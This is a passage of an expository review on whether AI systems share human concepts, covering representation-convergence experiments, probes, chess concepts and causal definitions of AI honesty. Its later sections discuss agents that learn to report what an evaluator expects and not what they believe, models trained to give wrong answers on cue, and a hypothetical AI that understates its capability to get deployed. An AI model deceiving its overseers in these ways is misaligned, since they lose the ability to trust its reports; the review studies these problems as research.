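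Some readers doubted that this was a defect. One argued that a little evidence should often change someone's concepts a lot, as when a short paper settles a dispute between two theories of the brain. Another thought that a realistic agent would keep "the channel works" and "the channel is broken" as separate hypotheses, each with its own concepts. Both replies are reasonable defenses of the agents, but they do not show that the guarantee holds. Even if a person and an AI in this position were both sensible, their latent variables would not correspond.

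*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* also describes possible repairs. For example, each agent could build its latent variable by resampling, which means drawing a random new value for each observable based on what the agent would expect after seeing the other one. The new values almost always match the message for the agent who trusts the channel, and are almost always unrelated noise for the other agent. The agents' variables would still differ by a million bits, but the agents would disagree by only about 100 bits about what each value implies for the observables. This approach gives a general bound, but the bound is mediocre and gets worse as the number of observables grows.

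The assumption is less demanding for everyday matters. The person and the AI need to agree only on the two observables in question, and an AI may not predict the location of a chair much better than a person does. The theorem is therefore more likely to apply to ordinary objects than in areas where the AI knows much more than we do.

### Are the things people value natural latents?

The theorem describes what follows if a concept is natural, but doesn't show that any particular value is. Wentworth and Lorell offer indirect evidence that shared concepts are common. Babies learn words from a handful of examples, so they must already have most of the relevant categories, and neural networks seem to contain many concepts that people recognize. In theory, too, systems that have limited capacity, or that can't rely on any single input, should often come to represent natural latents, because a natural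 latent is the smallest variable that mediates between the observables and the largest that is redundant across them.

One critic replies that today's AI systems all learn from text and pictures that people made, at a scale that people care about. Their concepts might match ours more because of that shared source than because of the structure of the world. A system that learned from other data, at another scale, might settle on other concepts. Measuring the similarity between trained networks can't easily show which explanation is right. One of the theorem's two authors has also warned that anyone who tries to apply this theory directly to language models is probably confused.

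Some things people value lack redundancy. For example, hardly anything on Earth shows whether your name is on a plaque that has left the solar system. A friend's happiness is more likely to be redundant. Suppose his mood lasts for weeks, he is as likely to be happy as not, and each day his smile or its absence matches his mood with probability 0.9, independently of other days. Judging his mood by the majority of nine days is then right about 99.9% of the time, so his mood is almost a natural latent over two periods of nine days. But if he might be pretending throughout, both periods reveal only whether he looks happy. How happy he looks is then redundant, but the actual happiness his friends care about may not be.

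The ventilated patient shows a further limit that remains even if the person's concept is natural and the AI agrees with her about the evidence. Suppose a hospital has seen 10,000 patients. Of these, 9,900 were healthy, 99 had neither a heartbeat nor brain function, and one was brain-dead on a ventilator. "Alive" could mean having a heartbeat ($X_1$), or it could mean having brain function ($X_2$).

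Both meanings mediate exactly, because each is identical to one of the observables. If "alive" means having a heartbeat, the only uncertainty arises when we observe only a patient's brain function and find none. This happens for 100 patients, of whom one has a heartbeat, so the average uncertainty is about 0.0008 bits. If "alive" means having brain function, it is about 0.0015 bits. Both concepts are therefore very good natural latents and, as the theorem implies, each almost determines the other.

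But plan B still scores 0.9 under one meaning and 0.3 under the other. The theorem's errors are averages over the patients the hospital has seen, while plan B puts 60% of patients into the state that used to occur once in 10,000. Among patients treated under plan B, the redundancy error for "has a heartbeat" rises from 0.0008 bits to about 0.41 bits. An agent's actions can make rare cases common, so a translation that is nearly perfect for predicting today's patients may work poorly for choosing their treatment.

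## Whether trained networks use human concepts: experiments to 2026

The theorems above give conditions under which one model's variables must be functions of another's. Experiments are needed to find out whether real networks share people's concepts. Researchers have compared networks with one another and with people, taught people concepts that came from a network, and built tools for reading a network's internal activity.

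### Do networks agree with one another?

A network turns each input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Each network has its own coordinates, so two networks' embeddings can't be compared directly. Instead, researchers usually compare which inputs each network places close together.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposed that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. If the hypothesis is right, translation maps should become simpler as AI systems improve. ARC had worried about the opposite, that a predictor's ontology would move further from ours as it got stronger.

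Huh and colleagues gave three reasons to expect convergence. Few representations work well for many tasks, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and training favours simple solutions. They also proved a result about an idealized world, in which every event has exactly one image and exactly one description. One kind of network learns to tell pairs of observations that occur close together from pairs drawn at random. The best such network gives events $a$ and $b$ a similarity of

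$$\log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

plus a constant. For example, if two events each have a probability of 1% and occur together with a probability of 0.5%, they coincide 50 times as often as chance predicts, and their similarity is $\ln 50$, or about 3.9. This number depends only on the events, so a network that sees images and one that reads descriptions end up with the same similarities.

The proof assumes a one-to-one match between events and observations, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real data lack it. For example, no photograph conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", and a description of a solar eclipse leaves out much of what a spectator sees.

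Huh and colleagues' main experiment used pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures that a vision model placed nearest to it. For its caption, they found the ten other captions that a language model placed nearest, and measured what fraction of the two lists matched. Better language models produced lists that matched the vision models' lists more closely, but the score reached only 0.16, where 1 would be perfect agreement and chance is about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 means strong agreement with some noise or mostly disagreement.

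### What the score of 0.16 means

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that some similarity scores rise with the size of the networks even when the networks have nothing in common. Wider networks produce more accidental similarity. Deeper networks have more layers to compare, which raises the score because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers.

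Their correction shuffles the captions so that they no longer belong to the pictures, and recalculates the score many times. This gives a threshold $\tau$ that unrelated data would rarely exceed. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the corrected score is

$$s_{cal} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\ 0\right)$$

The correction turns a raw score of 0.30 with a threshold of 0.20 into 0.125. Gröger and colleagues applied it to 204 pairs of vision and language models. For a common measure that uses the similarities between all items, the correlation between the score and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For the measure based on shared neighbours, it stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks increasingly match in which items are neighbours, while the match in overall layout may be mostly an artefact.

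*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison mixed up two differences, because neighbour lists are local but also ignore exact distances. The paper therefore compared minimum spanning trees, the shortest sets of links that connect all the items. Agreement on these links also grew with the models' capacity, but it was weaker when the links had to be similar in length too. So networks might share a large-scale structure of relations without sharing distances.

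That evidence is weaker than it looks. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, found that about 88% of the shared links join an item to its single nearest neighbour, so the tree mostly repeats the neighbour lists. They also questioned the correction by Gröger and colleagues. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, correcting the best score over all layers changed its correlation with model size from 0.68 to −0.85, and Shi and colleagues could predict the drop from features of individual models. When the layer was fixed in advance, the trend with model size kept its sign. They regard global convergence as an open question.

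The most serious challenge is that the original test used only 1,024 pictures, so a picture's ten nearest neighbours might be only loosely related to it. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with up to 15 million candidate neighbours. The shared fraction of the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of text models and pairs of image models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger test.

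One of their examples shows why. When the collection being searched is large enough, a vision model given a picture of a car finds another car in the same pose, while a language model given the caption finds a caption about the same make of car. Both matches are sensible, but they differ.

Shi and colleagues reply that the ten nearest items among millions are much closer than the ten nearest among a thousand, so at least part of the fall in agreement comes from testing finer distinctions. Koepke and colleagues would accept that, since they claim that the models share coarse structure and differ in detail. When they scaled the neighbour list to 1% of the collection, agreement stayed about the same at every collection size. Some of their other results fit that claim less well. In a separate test on labelled photographs, agreement about the order of items within a category reached 77–85% of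 the level that vision models reach with each other, compared with 51–58% for the order of all items together.

Sharing broad categories would be enough for many purposes. A person who wants a car and an AI that recognizes cars can probably understand each other even if they disagree about which two cars are most alike. But in the hospital example, the distinction that matters is between a healthy patient and a brain-dead one, who both belong to the broad category of patients with a heartbeat.

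The trend may also not extend to newer models or other kinds of network. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that recent ones with better scores on reasoning tests didn't agree more with vision models, contrary to the earlier trend. Almost all of this work concerns networks that process text or images. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes that convergence is largely unexplored in models that predict the effects of actions, which an agent would use to plan.

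Even perfect similarity between representations would not settle what they represent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the platonic hypothesis needs a stronger account of what fixes a representation's content, and that without one, researchers may mistake spurious correlation for representation. Newman's pebble example illustrates a similar point about structure in general.

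### Translating embeddings without a dictionary

A working translator between two models' representations is better evidence of a usable mapping between them than a similarity score. Jha, Zhang and colleagues built such a translator, vec2vec, for text embeddings (*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, 2025). It learns to convert one model's embeddings into another's without seeing any text that both models have embedded.

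The method trains on two non-overlapping sets of a million short passages, one for each model. A second network must be unable to tell the translated embeddings from the target model's own. Translating an embedding there and back has to return roughly the original numbers, and similar texts have to stay similar after translation. This resembles de Blanc's procedure, but a million passages presumably have a much less symmetrical structure than his corridor.

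The table shows how often the translated embedding was closer to the right text's embedding than to any other. There were 800 candidates for tweets and 8,192 for the other two kinds of text. All the translators were trained on questions and answers from Wikipedia.

| Translation between embedding models | Wikipedia questions and answers | Tweets | Medical records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite to GTR | 99% | 99% | 60% |
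| GTR to E5 | 84% | 53% | 1% |
| GTE to Stella | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first row is striking because untranslated Granite embeddings do no better than random guessing. The last row is less impressive, since GTE and Stella are built on the same network and their embeddings of the Wikipedia texts match correctly without translation.

The medical records are the best test of whether a map works on unfamiliar material, and the results vary widely. Even the worst translator in the table did better than chance, placing the right record at about rank 1,400 on average, compared with about 4,100 for random guessing, but it is too inaccurate to rely on for patient care. Translations to or from CLIP, a model trained partly on images, found the right text between 0% and 72% of the time.

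Training is also unstable, so Jha and colleagues ran it several times and kept the best result. Someone translating an AI's concepts this way would need to identify the best run, which could be difficult without known pairs. Every model in the study also learned from text that people wrote. The success shows that different networks can extract compatible structure from such text, but not that this structure matches the one in people's heads.

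### Comparing networks with people

Psychologists have long studied concepts with the odd-one-out task, in which a person sees three objects and picks the one least like the others. With enough answers, researchers can work out which features of objects people pay attention to. Du, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Human-like Object Concept Representations Emerge Naturally in Multimodal Large Language Models*, gave this task to a language model and a model that also processes images, and collected 4.7 million judgements about 1,854 natural objects.

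Sixty-six dimensions were enough to predict the models' choices well. Many were easy to interpret, and the objects formed groups much like those in people's judgements. The dimensions also corresponded to patterns of activity in brain areas that respond to bodies, places and faces.

The task works even for a network that can't follow instructions. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* computed a vision network's choices from its internal activity, treating the two objects with the most similar activity as the pair and the third as the odd one out.

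Models trained on text alone seem to learn concepts that are like people's in many ways. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports that concepts inferred by language models predict people's judgements and resemble patterns of brain activity. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) compared people with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 4,442 words. Both models were close to people on dimensions such as emotion, but weaker on those that involve the senses or movement. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, and the study links its gains to training on images.

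Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) report less favourable results in *From Tokens to Thoughts*. They compared more than 40 language models with classic psychological data on 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as birds and furniture. People had rated how typical each item was of its category. For instance, a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin.

One test grouped the items by their embeddings and compared the groups with the human categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the models averaged about 0.55 at their best layer. Size made little difference. A 340-million-parameter version of BERT, an older language model, scored 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times larger.

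The other test was whether the embedding of "bird" is closer to that of "robin" than to that of "penguin". For most models, the correlation between an item's closeness to its category name and people's ratings of its typicality was below 0.2. The layers that best separated categories did worse on this test than the input layer.

Shani and colleagues attribute the difference to a trade-off between compression and meaning. They score a set of categories by adding the information needed to specify an item's category to the spread of embeddings within each category. A lower score means the categories are more efficient. For example, if eight items are divided into two groups of four, specifying an item's category takes one bit. The models' groups always scored lower than the human categories. They conclude that models compress heavily, while people keep less efficient concepts that support flexible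 reasoning.

The typicality result is better evidence than the efficiency score. The spread used in that score is a distance between embeddings, which the algorithm that forms the models' groups is designed to make small. Human categories weren't formed this way, so their worse score is weak evidence about people. Even the typicality test covers only one way a model might store typicality. A model might represent a penguin's oddness somewhere other than in its distance from "bird", and could still answer correctly if asked. The study also needed access to embeddings, so it left out closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude.

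If the typicality result holds more generally, it matters most for unfamiliar cases. Two minds can agree that robins and sparrows are birds but use different criteria, and the difference appears only with an animal that meets some of the criteria and not others. The brain-dead patient on a ventilator is likewise atypical, whether classed as living or dead.

### Chess concepts that people lacked

An AI might also have useful concepts that no person has. Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for such concepts in AlphaZero and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

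Schut et al. (2023) began with chess positions where AlphaZero's search had chosen one line of play over a clearly worse one. They looked for a direction in the network's internal activity that distinguished the two lines, and treated it as a candidate concept. Most candidates were not worth teaching, so they kept only those that passed two tests. First, a weaker version of AlphaZero had to be able to learn the concept from examples and then choose the right moves in new positions. Second, the concept had to be new, which they judged by whether activity recorded from AlphaZero's own games could reconstruct it more accurately than activity recorded from human games.

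Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts, saw AlphaZero's preferred moves in those positions, and tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions. Four players are too few to show how large the effect is, and practice could explain part of it, but the result is reasonable evidence that the best human players can learn some concepts that are new to them.

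This result counts against the most pessimistic view of ontology mismatch, on which an AI's concepts are alien to people. A person can sometimes learn a variable that their model lacks. The result is limited, though, because Schut and colleagues kept only concepts that another network could learn from examples. It remains unclear how much of AlphaZero's knowledge fails that test, or passes it but still can't be learned by people.

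Chess is also an easy case for values, because AlphaZero and the grandmasters use the same board, legal moves and definition of winning. A new concept changes how a player tries to win, but not what counts as a win. In the terms used earlier, they share an outcome space and differ only in the variables they use for planning. By contrast, what doctors learned about brain function in the 1950s gave them a new variable and also made it unclear what they had meant by keeping someone alive.

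### Tools for reading concepts out of a network

Schut and colleagues could check a chess concept by seeing whether it worked in actual play. For most concepts, researchers need another way to find out what a network represents. Lang and Forré suggested that sparse autoencoders could supply the features for a covering model. Their approach would be simplest if every network had one correct list of features.

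A network apparently has no single set of features, or at least sparse autoencoders don't find one. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting values. In one case, only 30% of about 131,000 features learned from the language model Llama 3 8B were shared between runs. Some autoencoder designs gave more stable results than others. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating the features as a useful way to divide up the model's activity rather than as a complete list of what the model uses.

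Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. Larger autoencoders found features that smaller ones had missed. Many features could also be broken down. For example, a feature for Einstein split into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

This is a smaller problem for Lang and Forré's proposal than for any plan in which people look through the list for the entry called "diamond" or "happy". Covering requires only that some weighted sum of the AI's features recovers each of the person's concepts, and two quite different lists can both allow that. Whether the list contains such an entry may depend on the random starting values, as well as on the size the researchers chose.

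Researchers can also decide in advance what to look for and train a probe, a simple classifier, to detect it in a network's internal activity. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues tested whether probes could do the job of ARC's direct translator in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023). They trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the question, and to answer correctly otherwise. The probes had to find the correct answer even when the model gave a wrong one.

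The probes often succeeded, especially in the middle layers. The score was the chance that a true statement would be rated higher than a false one. The best method recovered 89% of the gap in score between the models' truthful and untruthful answers, and 75% when the questions were harder than those the probe was trained on. For example, if truthful answers scored 0.9 and untruthful ones scored 0.4, recovering 89% of the gap would give a score of about 0.85.

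So a model can represent the right answer separately from the answer it gives, and a simple probe can find that representation. This is encouraging for ARC's reporter, because the probe could in principle have learned the human simulator instead. But the experimenters had created Bob's errors and knew the correct answers, which already made sense in human terms. The experiment shows that a probe can extend from easy questions to harder ones of the same kind, but it doesn't test whether a probe can translate a concept that the model divides up differently from humans.

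*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes oracles, which are language models trained to take another model's internal activity as input and answer questions about it in ordinary language. This removes the need for a separate probe for each question. The oracles could report facts and harmful tendencies that further training had put into a model, even when the text the model was reading contained no sign of them. The best oracles beat other methods on three of four tests.

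The oracle is closer than any earlier tool to the reporter that ARC imagined, and it has the same weakness, because a human simulator could also do well on the training questions. If the model has no variable that corresponds to a word in the question, the oracle may still give a fluent but misleading answer.

### Barnett's argument

In *Evaluating the Historical Value Misspecification Argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI risk and forecasting, argued that language models had already removed much of the difficulty of specifying human values. One of his examples came from a talk by Nate Soares of MIRI, who used a story about Mickey Mouse to show how much a simple goal leaves out. Mickey enchants a broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom floods the workshop because its utility function counts only whether the cauldron is full.

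Barnett pointed out that if you describe the flooded workshop to GPT-4, the strongest public model at the time, you will get the answer that this is not what Mickey wanted. Programmers therefore have a function that scores ordinary outcomes about as well as a typical person would, which earlier writers had expected to be very hard to get. They can run it whenever they like, without writing down what people value. Barnett did not claim that this solves alignment as a whole.

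Yudkowsky and Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, replied that they had never expected a capable AI to have trouble understanding what people want. They said the hard part was getting the AI to want it too. Barnett answered that his claim was about whether people can access that understanding. Designers can make little use of it if it stays inside the AI, but anyone can get GPT-4's judgements by asking. This disagreement resembles the one between Ngo and Wentworth, and here too the question of motivation can be set aside.

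The newer evidence supports Barnett on ordinary concepts. Models group familiar objects much as people do, and they seem able to learn most of those groupings from text alone. The probes and oracles also support him, since they suggest that some of the correct information in a model is accessible even when its answers are wrong. The fear that a trained network would have no counterpart at all to "happy" or "bird" looks much less plausible than it did in 2011.

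His argument is weaker as a solution to ontology mismatch, because GPT-4 scores descriptions in English. An agent's model contains states, so it still takes a translation map to turn each state into a description that GPT-4 can judge. In the SmartVault, a description based on the camera would describe the diamond as in its place even if it were gone, and GPT-4 would approve. An agent that plans in English may need little translation, since its plans are already descriptions, but its words may still leave out some of its internal activity, as the quirky models show.

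An agent's plans can also change which outcomes are common, as plan B did in the hospital, so a map that judges ordinary outcomes well may not stay reliable. An agent that searches for highly rated plans will tend to move towards unusual states whenever its map overrates them.

Where people are undecided, a defender of Barnett could fairly reply that they have no better answer, so no one can ask more of a model than to judge as well as a person. An answer from GPT-4 that a brain-dead patient's status is disputed, for example, would describe the human concept correctly. But the agent still has to choose between plan A and plan B, and an accurate report of the dispute doesn't supply the missing utility. In other cases, such as the diamond replaced by a perfect fake, people would agree once they understood the facts, and the model's answer can be plainly wrong.

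The comparisons with people described here used birds, furniture and everyday objects, where a person and a network that learned from human text are most likely to agree. A more informative test would use cases where the candidate translations give different answers, explain the facts to people, and compare their judgements with the model's. The chess study came closest to this design because it searched for concepts that human games lacked. Its answers could be checked on a chessboard, but there is no equivalent check for whether a patient is alive.

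## Causal definitions of alignment and honesty that assume shared variables, 2021–2026

Researchers have to define what it means for an AI to report its beliefs honestly or act on a person's values before they can test whether it does. Since 2021, several papers have offered definitions precise enough to prove theorems about. Most of these definitions assume that the same set of variables describes the world for both the person and the AI.

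### An attribute missing from the objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, asked what happens when an AI's objective leaves out something a person cares about. In their model, a state of the world is a list of $L$ numbers, one for each attribute that matters to her. More of any attribute is better, but limited resources rule out some combinations. She can't describe everything she values, so she gives the AI a proxy utility function that depends on only $J < L$ of the attributes. The AI then keeps changing the world to increase the proxy's value.

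One of their examples is a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and their utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality. Suppose, with starting values chosen for illustration, that no attribute can fall below zero:

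| | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The designers gain at first, then lose more than they gained. The robot can settle only where every omitted attribute is at its minimum, because otherwise it could reduce one a little and use the freed resources to raise the proxy.

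The main theorem gives a condition under which the loss has no limit. For every level of utility, the possible states with at least that much utility must form a compact set. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. If the condition holds and an omitted attribute can fall far enough, optimizing any incomplete proxy will eventually drive true utility below any given level. The condition is also necessary for a guarantee this general.

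The robot in this model can represent well-being, since every state includes a number for it, but it has no reason to protect it. The designers could therefore add well-being to the proxy or tell the robot to leave it unchanged. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot holds every omitted attribute constant, a suitable proxy agrees exactly with true utility.

Neither remedy works if well-being is missing from the robot's model as well as its objective, because the robot then has no number to increase or hold constant. It could avoid changing anything at all, but that would make it useless. As with the coffee robot, whose model lacked the calorie budget, the loss is well defined only because the analyst has a complete list.

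### Causal influence diagrams

Much of the later work uses causal influence diagrams, which show what an agent can observe, what it decides and what it is trying to achieve. Circles represent chance variables, which are facts about the environment such as rainfall. Squares represent decisions and diamonds represent utilities. An arrow usually means one variable directly influences another, but an arrow from a variable into a decision means the agent sees the variable before it decides.

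Every variable except the decisions has a probability distribution that depends on the variables pointing to it. The agent chooses a policy, which sets the probabilities for the decisions. The diagram also shows the effects of an intervention. If someone jams a wind gauge so that it always reads zero, the probabilities for its reading change, but the rule that generates the wind stays the same.

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl and colleagues use these diagrams to make ARC's problem precise. Their main example is a system that answers questions about the weather using a report of the temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Someone asks it whether the sun was shining. The report doesn't mention sunshine, but sunshine affects the measurements, so the system may be able to infer it.

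The developers also see only the report, and they can't base a reward on something they can't observe. The diagram therefore has arrows from sunshine to the measurements but none from sunshine to the utility. Whether a variable is latent depends on the observer. Neptune was latent for the astronomers who inferred its position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, until Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846.

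### Truthful answers and honest answers

Friedl and colleagues distinguish the true causal model of the environment, $M^*$, from the agent's own model, $M^A$. An answer $y$ to a question about a variable $Y$ is truthful if $Y$ really equals $y$. It is honest if $y$ is the most probable value of $Y$ in the agent's model, given what the agent has observed. In symbols, if $o$ stands for those observations, the answer $y$ is honest when

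$$\Pr_{M^A}(Y = y \mid o) \geq \Pr_{M^A}(Y = \hat y \mid o)$$

for every other possible value $\hat y$.

Honesty and truthfulness can differ. A football referee who relies on a linesman's mistaken report makes an honest call that isn't truthful. So does a referee who overrules a correct report because he wrongly thinks his linesmen have taken bribes. The first referee lacked correct information, while the second had it but had a wrong model of his linesmen.

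If an agent has neither problem, honesty and truthfulness coincide. Friedl and colleagues prove this for almost all environments of a certain kind, if the agent's observations settle the value of $Y$ and the agent is capable enough. If developers therefore try to get honesty by rewarding true answers, the reward will in practice come from an evaluator, who can only compare the agent's answer with her own best guess.

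One theorem concerns an evaluator whose mistakes the agent can predict. Suppose that, given a certain report, the probability that the sun was shining is 0.7. The evaluator believes that rain rules out sunshine, so with probability 0.8 she will say there was no sun. If the agent scores 1 for matching her and 0 otherwise, the honest answer scores 0.2 on average and the dishonest one scores 0.8. The theorem covers "robustly capable" agents, which choose the best policy under every intervention they face. Such an agent will say there was no sun, although its accurate model implies there was. Every robustly capable agent therefore becomes an "evaluation simulator", a more general version of ARC's human simulator.

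Friedl and colleagues call an agent honest only if all of its answers are honest, so a single predictable mistake is enough to make it dishonest. Even an evaluation simulator that counts as dishonest under this definition still answers honestly wherever the evaluator's judgement agrees with its own.

Their impossibility theorem covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. For example, an engineer might correctly label every program in the training set but miss subtle faults in programs written to deceive her. As with ARC's two reporters, training can't distinguish telling the truth from matching the engineer. The proof uses an agent that has an accurate model and always tries to match her. This agent is optimal throughout training, so a training strategy that is indifferent between agents that are optimal in training may produce it. When the agent meets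 a faulty program that would fool the engineer, it calls the program correct even though its model implies that it is faulty.

The theorem shows that this outcome is possible, but not how likely it is. It also does not cover strategies that favor some optimal agents over others, as ARC tried to do by penalizing complexity and computation time. Another such strategy is to examine the agents' internal workings, and the theorem is best read as a reason to do so.

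### Asking about storms when the agent models only wind

These definitions assume that $M^*$ and $M^A$ contain the same variables, and that every question clearly refers to one of them. Friedl and colleagues state both assumptions and say that, without them, it may be difficult even to define ELK for an AI that conceives of the world very differently. For example, the definition of honesty compares the probabilities of different values of $Y$ in the agent's model. If that model doesn't contain $Y$, there are no probabilities to compare, so no answer counts as honest or dishonest.

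Suppose a weather system models only wind speed. It assigns a probability of 0.4 to winds below 50 km/h, 0.3 to winds from 50 to 75, and 0.3 to winds above 75. Someone asks it whether there will be a storm.

| What "storm" means | Probability of a storm | Honest answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wind above 50 km/h | 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 | Yes |
| Wind above 75 km/h | 0.3 | No |

Whether "yes" is honest depends on a threshold that the system's model doesn't contain, even though the system hides nothing and its probabilities may be perfect. If speeds within the middle band are equally likely, the honest answer changes at a threshold of about 58 km/h. The person could state her threshold if she had one, but she may have learned the word from thunder and broken branches and never needed a number.

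Even with a threshold linking the system's terms to the person's, the honest answer can depend on whether the system picks the most probable category before or after translating. Suppose a storm means wind above 50 km/h, and the system divides wind speeds into three bands, one below 50 and two above. If someone asks which band the wind will be in, the honest answer is the band below 50, which is the most probable of the three at 0.4. In the person's terms, that means "no storm". But if the system first adds the probabilities of the two higher bands, it gets 0.6 for a storm, so the honest answer is "storm".

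The most probable value of a variable depends on how finely the model divides it. A translation rule therefore also has to specify whether it applies to the agent's probabilities or to its final answers. Friedl and colleagues mention that one could ask for the agent's credence instead of its best guess. An answer of "60%" would avoid the problem of how finely to divide the variable, but it would still depend on the threshold.

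Ontology mismatch makes honesty harder to define, but it doesn't make the evaluation simulator's dishonest reporting harder to learn. The evaluator will say either "storm" or "no storm", and the system can learn from her past labels to predict which. What she would say can be well defined even when the system's own belief about storms isn't.

### What robust behaviour reveals about an agent's model

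Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved a theorem that seems to support the idea that a sufficiently capable agent must have the right variables. The result about honesty and truthfulness relies on this theorem. It concerns agents that know about an intervention in advance and must choose well after it without further training. One example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have received a treatment that cures some diseases and has side effects.

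The theorem applies to decisions that don't affect the relevant parts of the environment, such as predictions and diagnoses. In almost all such cases, an agent's best policies under every intervention of a certain kind determine the causal graph and the probabilities for all the variables that influence its utility. If the agent performs slightly below the optimum, an observer can still recover an approximate model, with errors that grow in proportion to the shortfall.

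An agent's behaviour can reveal a probability in its model. For example, an agent earns 1 if it carries an umbrella when it rains or leaves it at home when it doesn't, and 0 otherwise. An observer wants to know $p$, the probability of rain in the agent's model. She tells the agent that someone will make it rain with probability $q$, and otherwise nobody will interfere. The probability of rain is now $q + (1 - q)p$, and the agent should switch to carrying the umbrella when this passes one half. If it switches at $q = 0.375$, $p$ must be 0.2. Richens and Everitt use mixtures of interventions like this one to work out the rest of the model.

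But the observer chose the variable "rain", knew the agent's utility function and described the intervention in her own terms. In the theorem, too, the analyst supplies the variables that the recovered model uses. Suppose one analyst defines a storm as wind above 50 km/h and another as wind above 75, and the same agent responds perfectly to interventions on either. Each analyst will recover a correct model that contains their own kind of storm. The theorem doesn't show that the agent uses either variable. Richens and Everitt describe the policy as "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, meaning that someone with the policy could work out whatever the model implies.

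The result is still encouraging for translation, because if an agent reliably adapts to changes that people describe in their own terms, people could calculate from its behaviour what it expects in those terms. But to adapt in this way, the agent must already respond correctly to statements such as "there will be more storms", which is most of what a translation would have to achieve.

The theorem also assumes a fixed set of variables. Richens and Everitt give a change in that set as an example of a shift that is not naturally an intervention. An agent could therefore satisfy the theorem for the variables doctors used before ventilators and still offer no guidance about the brain-dead patient. What an agent has to learn also depends on its tasks. According to the follow-up paper *General agents contain world models* (2025), an optimal agent that looks only one step ahead doesn't need to learn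 the probabilities of moving from one state to another.

### Giving each party its own diagram

*Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) allows each agent to have a different model of the situation. A MAID, or multi-agent influence diagram, extends a causal influence diagram to several agents.

In their example, a human decides whether to deploy an AI after it reports its level of capability, which is high with probability 0.1 and low otherwise. She can see the true level and is testing the AI's honesty. She gets 1 for deploying an honest AI, −5 for deploying a dishonest one, and 0 for not deploying it. The AI gets 1 if she deploys it and −1 if she doesn't. It wrongly believes that she can't see its capability and that she is testing whether it is dangerous.

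In the solution that Foxabbott and colleagues recommend, each party does what is best given its own beliefs, including its beliefs about the other. The AI always reports low capability and expects the human to deploy it every time, for a utility of 1. She actually deploys it only when the report is true, which is 90% of the time, so its average utility is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, less than the 1 it would have got by telling the truth.

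Here the two models contain the same variables and differ over what the human sees and wants. The framework doesn't require shared variables. Each party assigns probabilities to a set of possible diagrams, and those diagrams could contain different variables, such as wind speeds in one and storms in another.

The framework has no rule that connects a storm in one diagram to a wind speed in another. It links diagrams through what an agent can see and do. For their recommended solution, Foxabbott and colleagues assume that any combination of observations and available actions an agent could face also appears in at least one diagram the agent considers possible. This is enough to predict what each party will do, but not to decide whether the system's answer about storms is honest.

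The framework therefore replaces a shared state space with a shared set of models. Someone has to specify every model in the set, including an "objective" one, although Foxabbott and colleagues note that the objective model could just be the modeller's own view. They suggest applying the framework to ELK, and Friedl and colleagues also see it as a possible approach to ontology mismatch. Researchers could use it to represent two ontologies, but they would have to add the translation between them.

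### Economists' models of unawareness

Economists have studied a similar problem called unawareness. Never having thought of a possibility differs from considering it unlikely. A 1998 theorem by Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini seemed to show that ordinary models, which use one set of states for everyone, can't represent this difference.

In 2006, Heifetz, Meier and Schipper responded with a model that has many sets of states. *Preference-Based Unawareness* (2013) describes these sets as a lattice, in which some have a richer vocabulary than others. A projection translates each state of a richer set into a state of a poorer one by erasing the facts that the poorer set can't express. According to *Implicit Knowledge in Unawareness Structures* (2023), the states that an agent considers possible may belong to a poorer set than the actual state does. Projecting to a poorer set doesn't change what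 the agent knows in that set's vocabulary.

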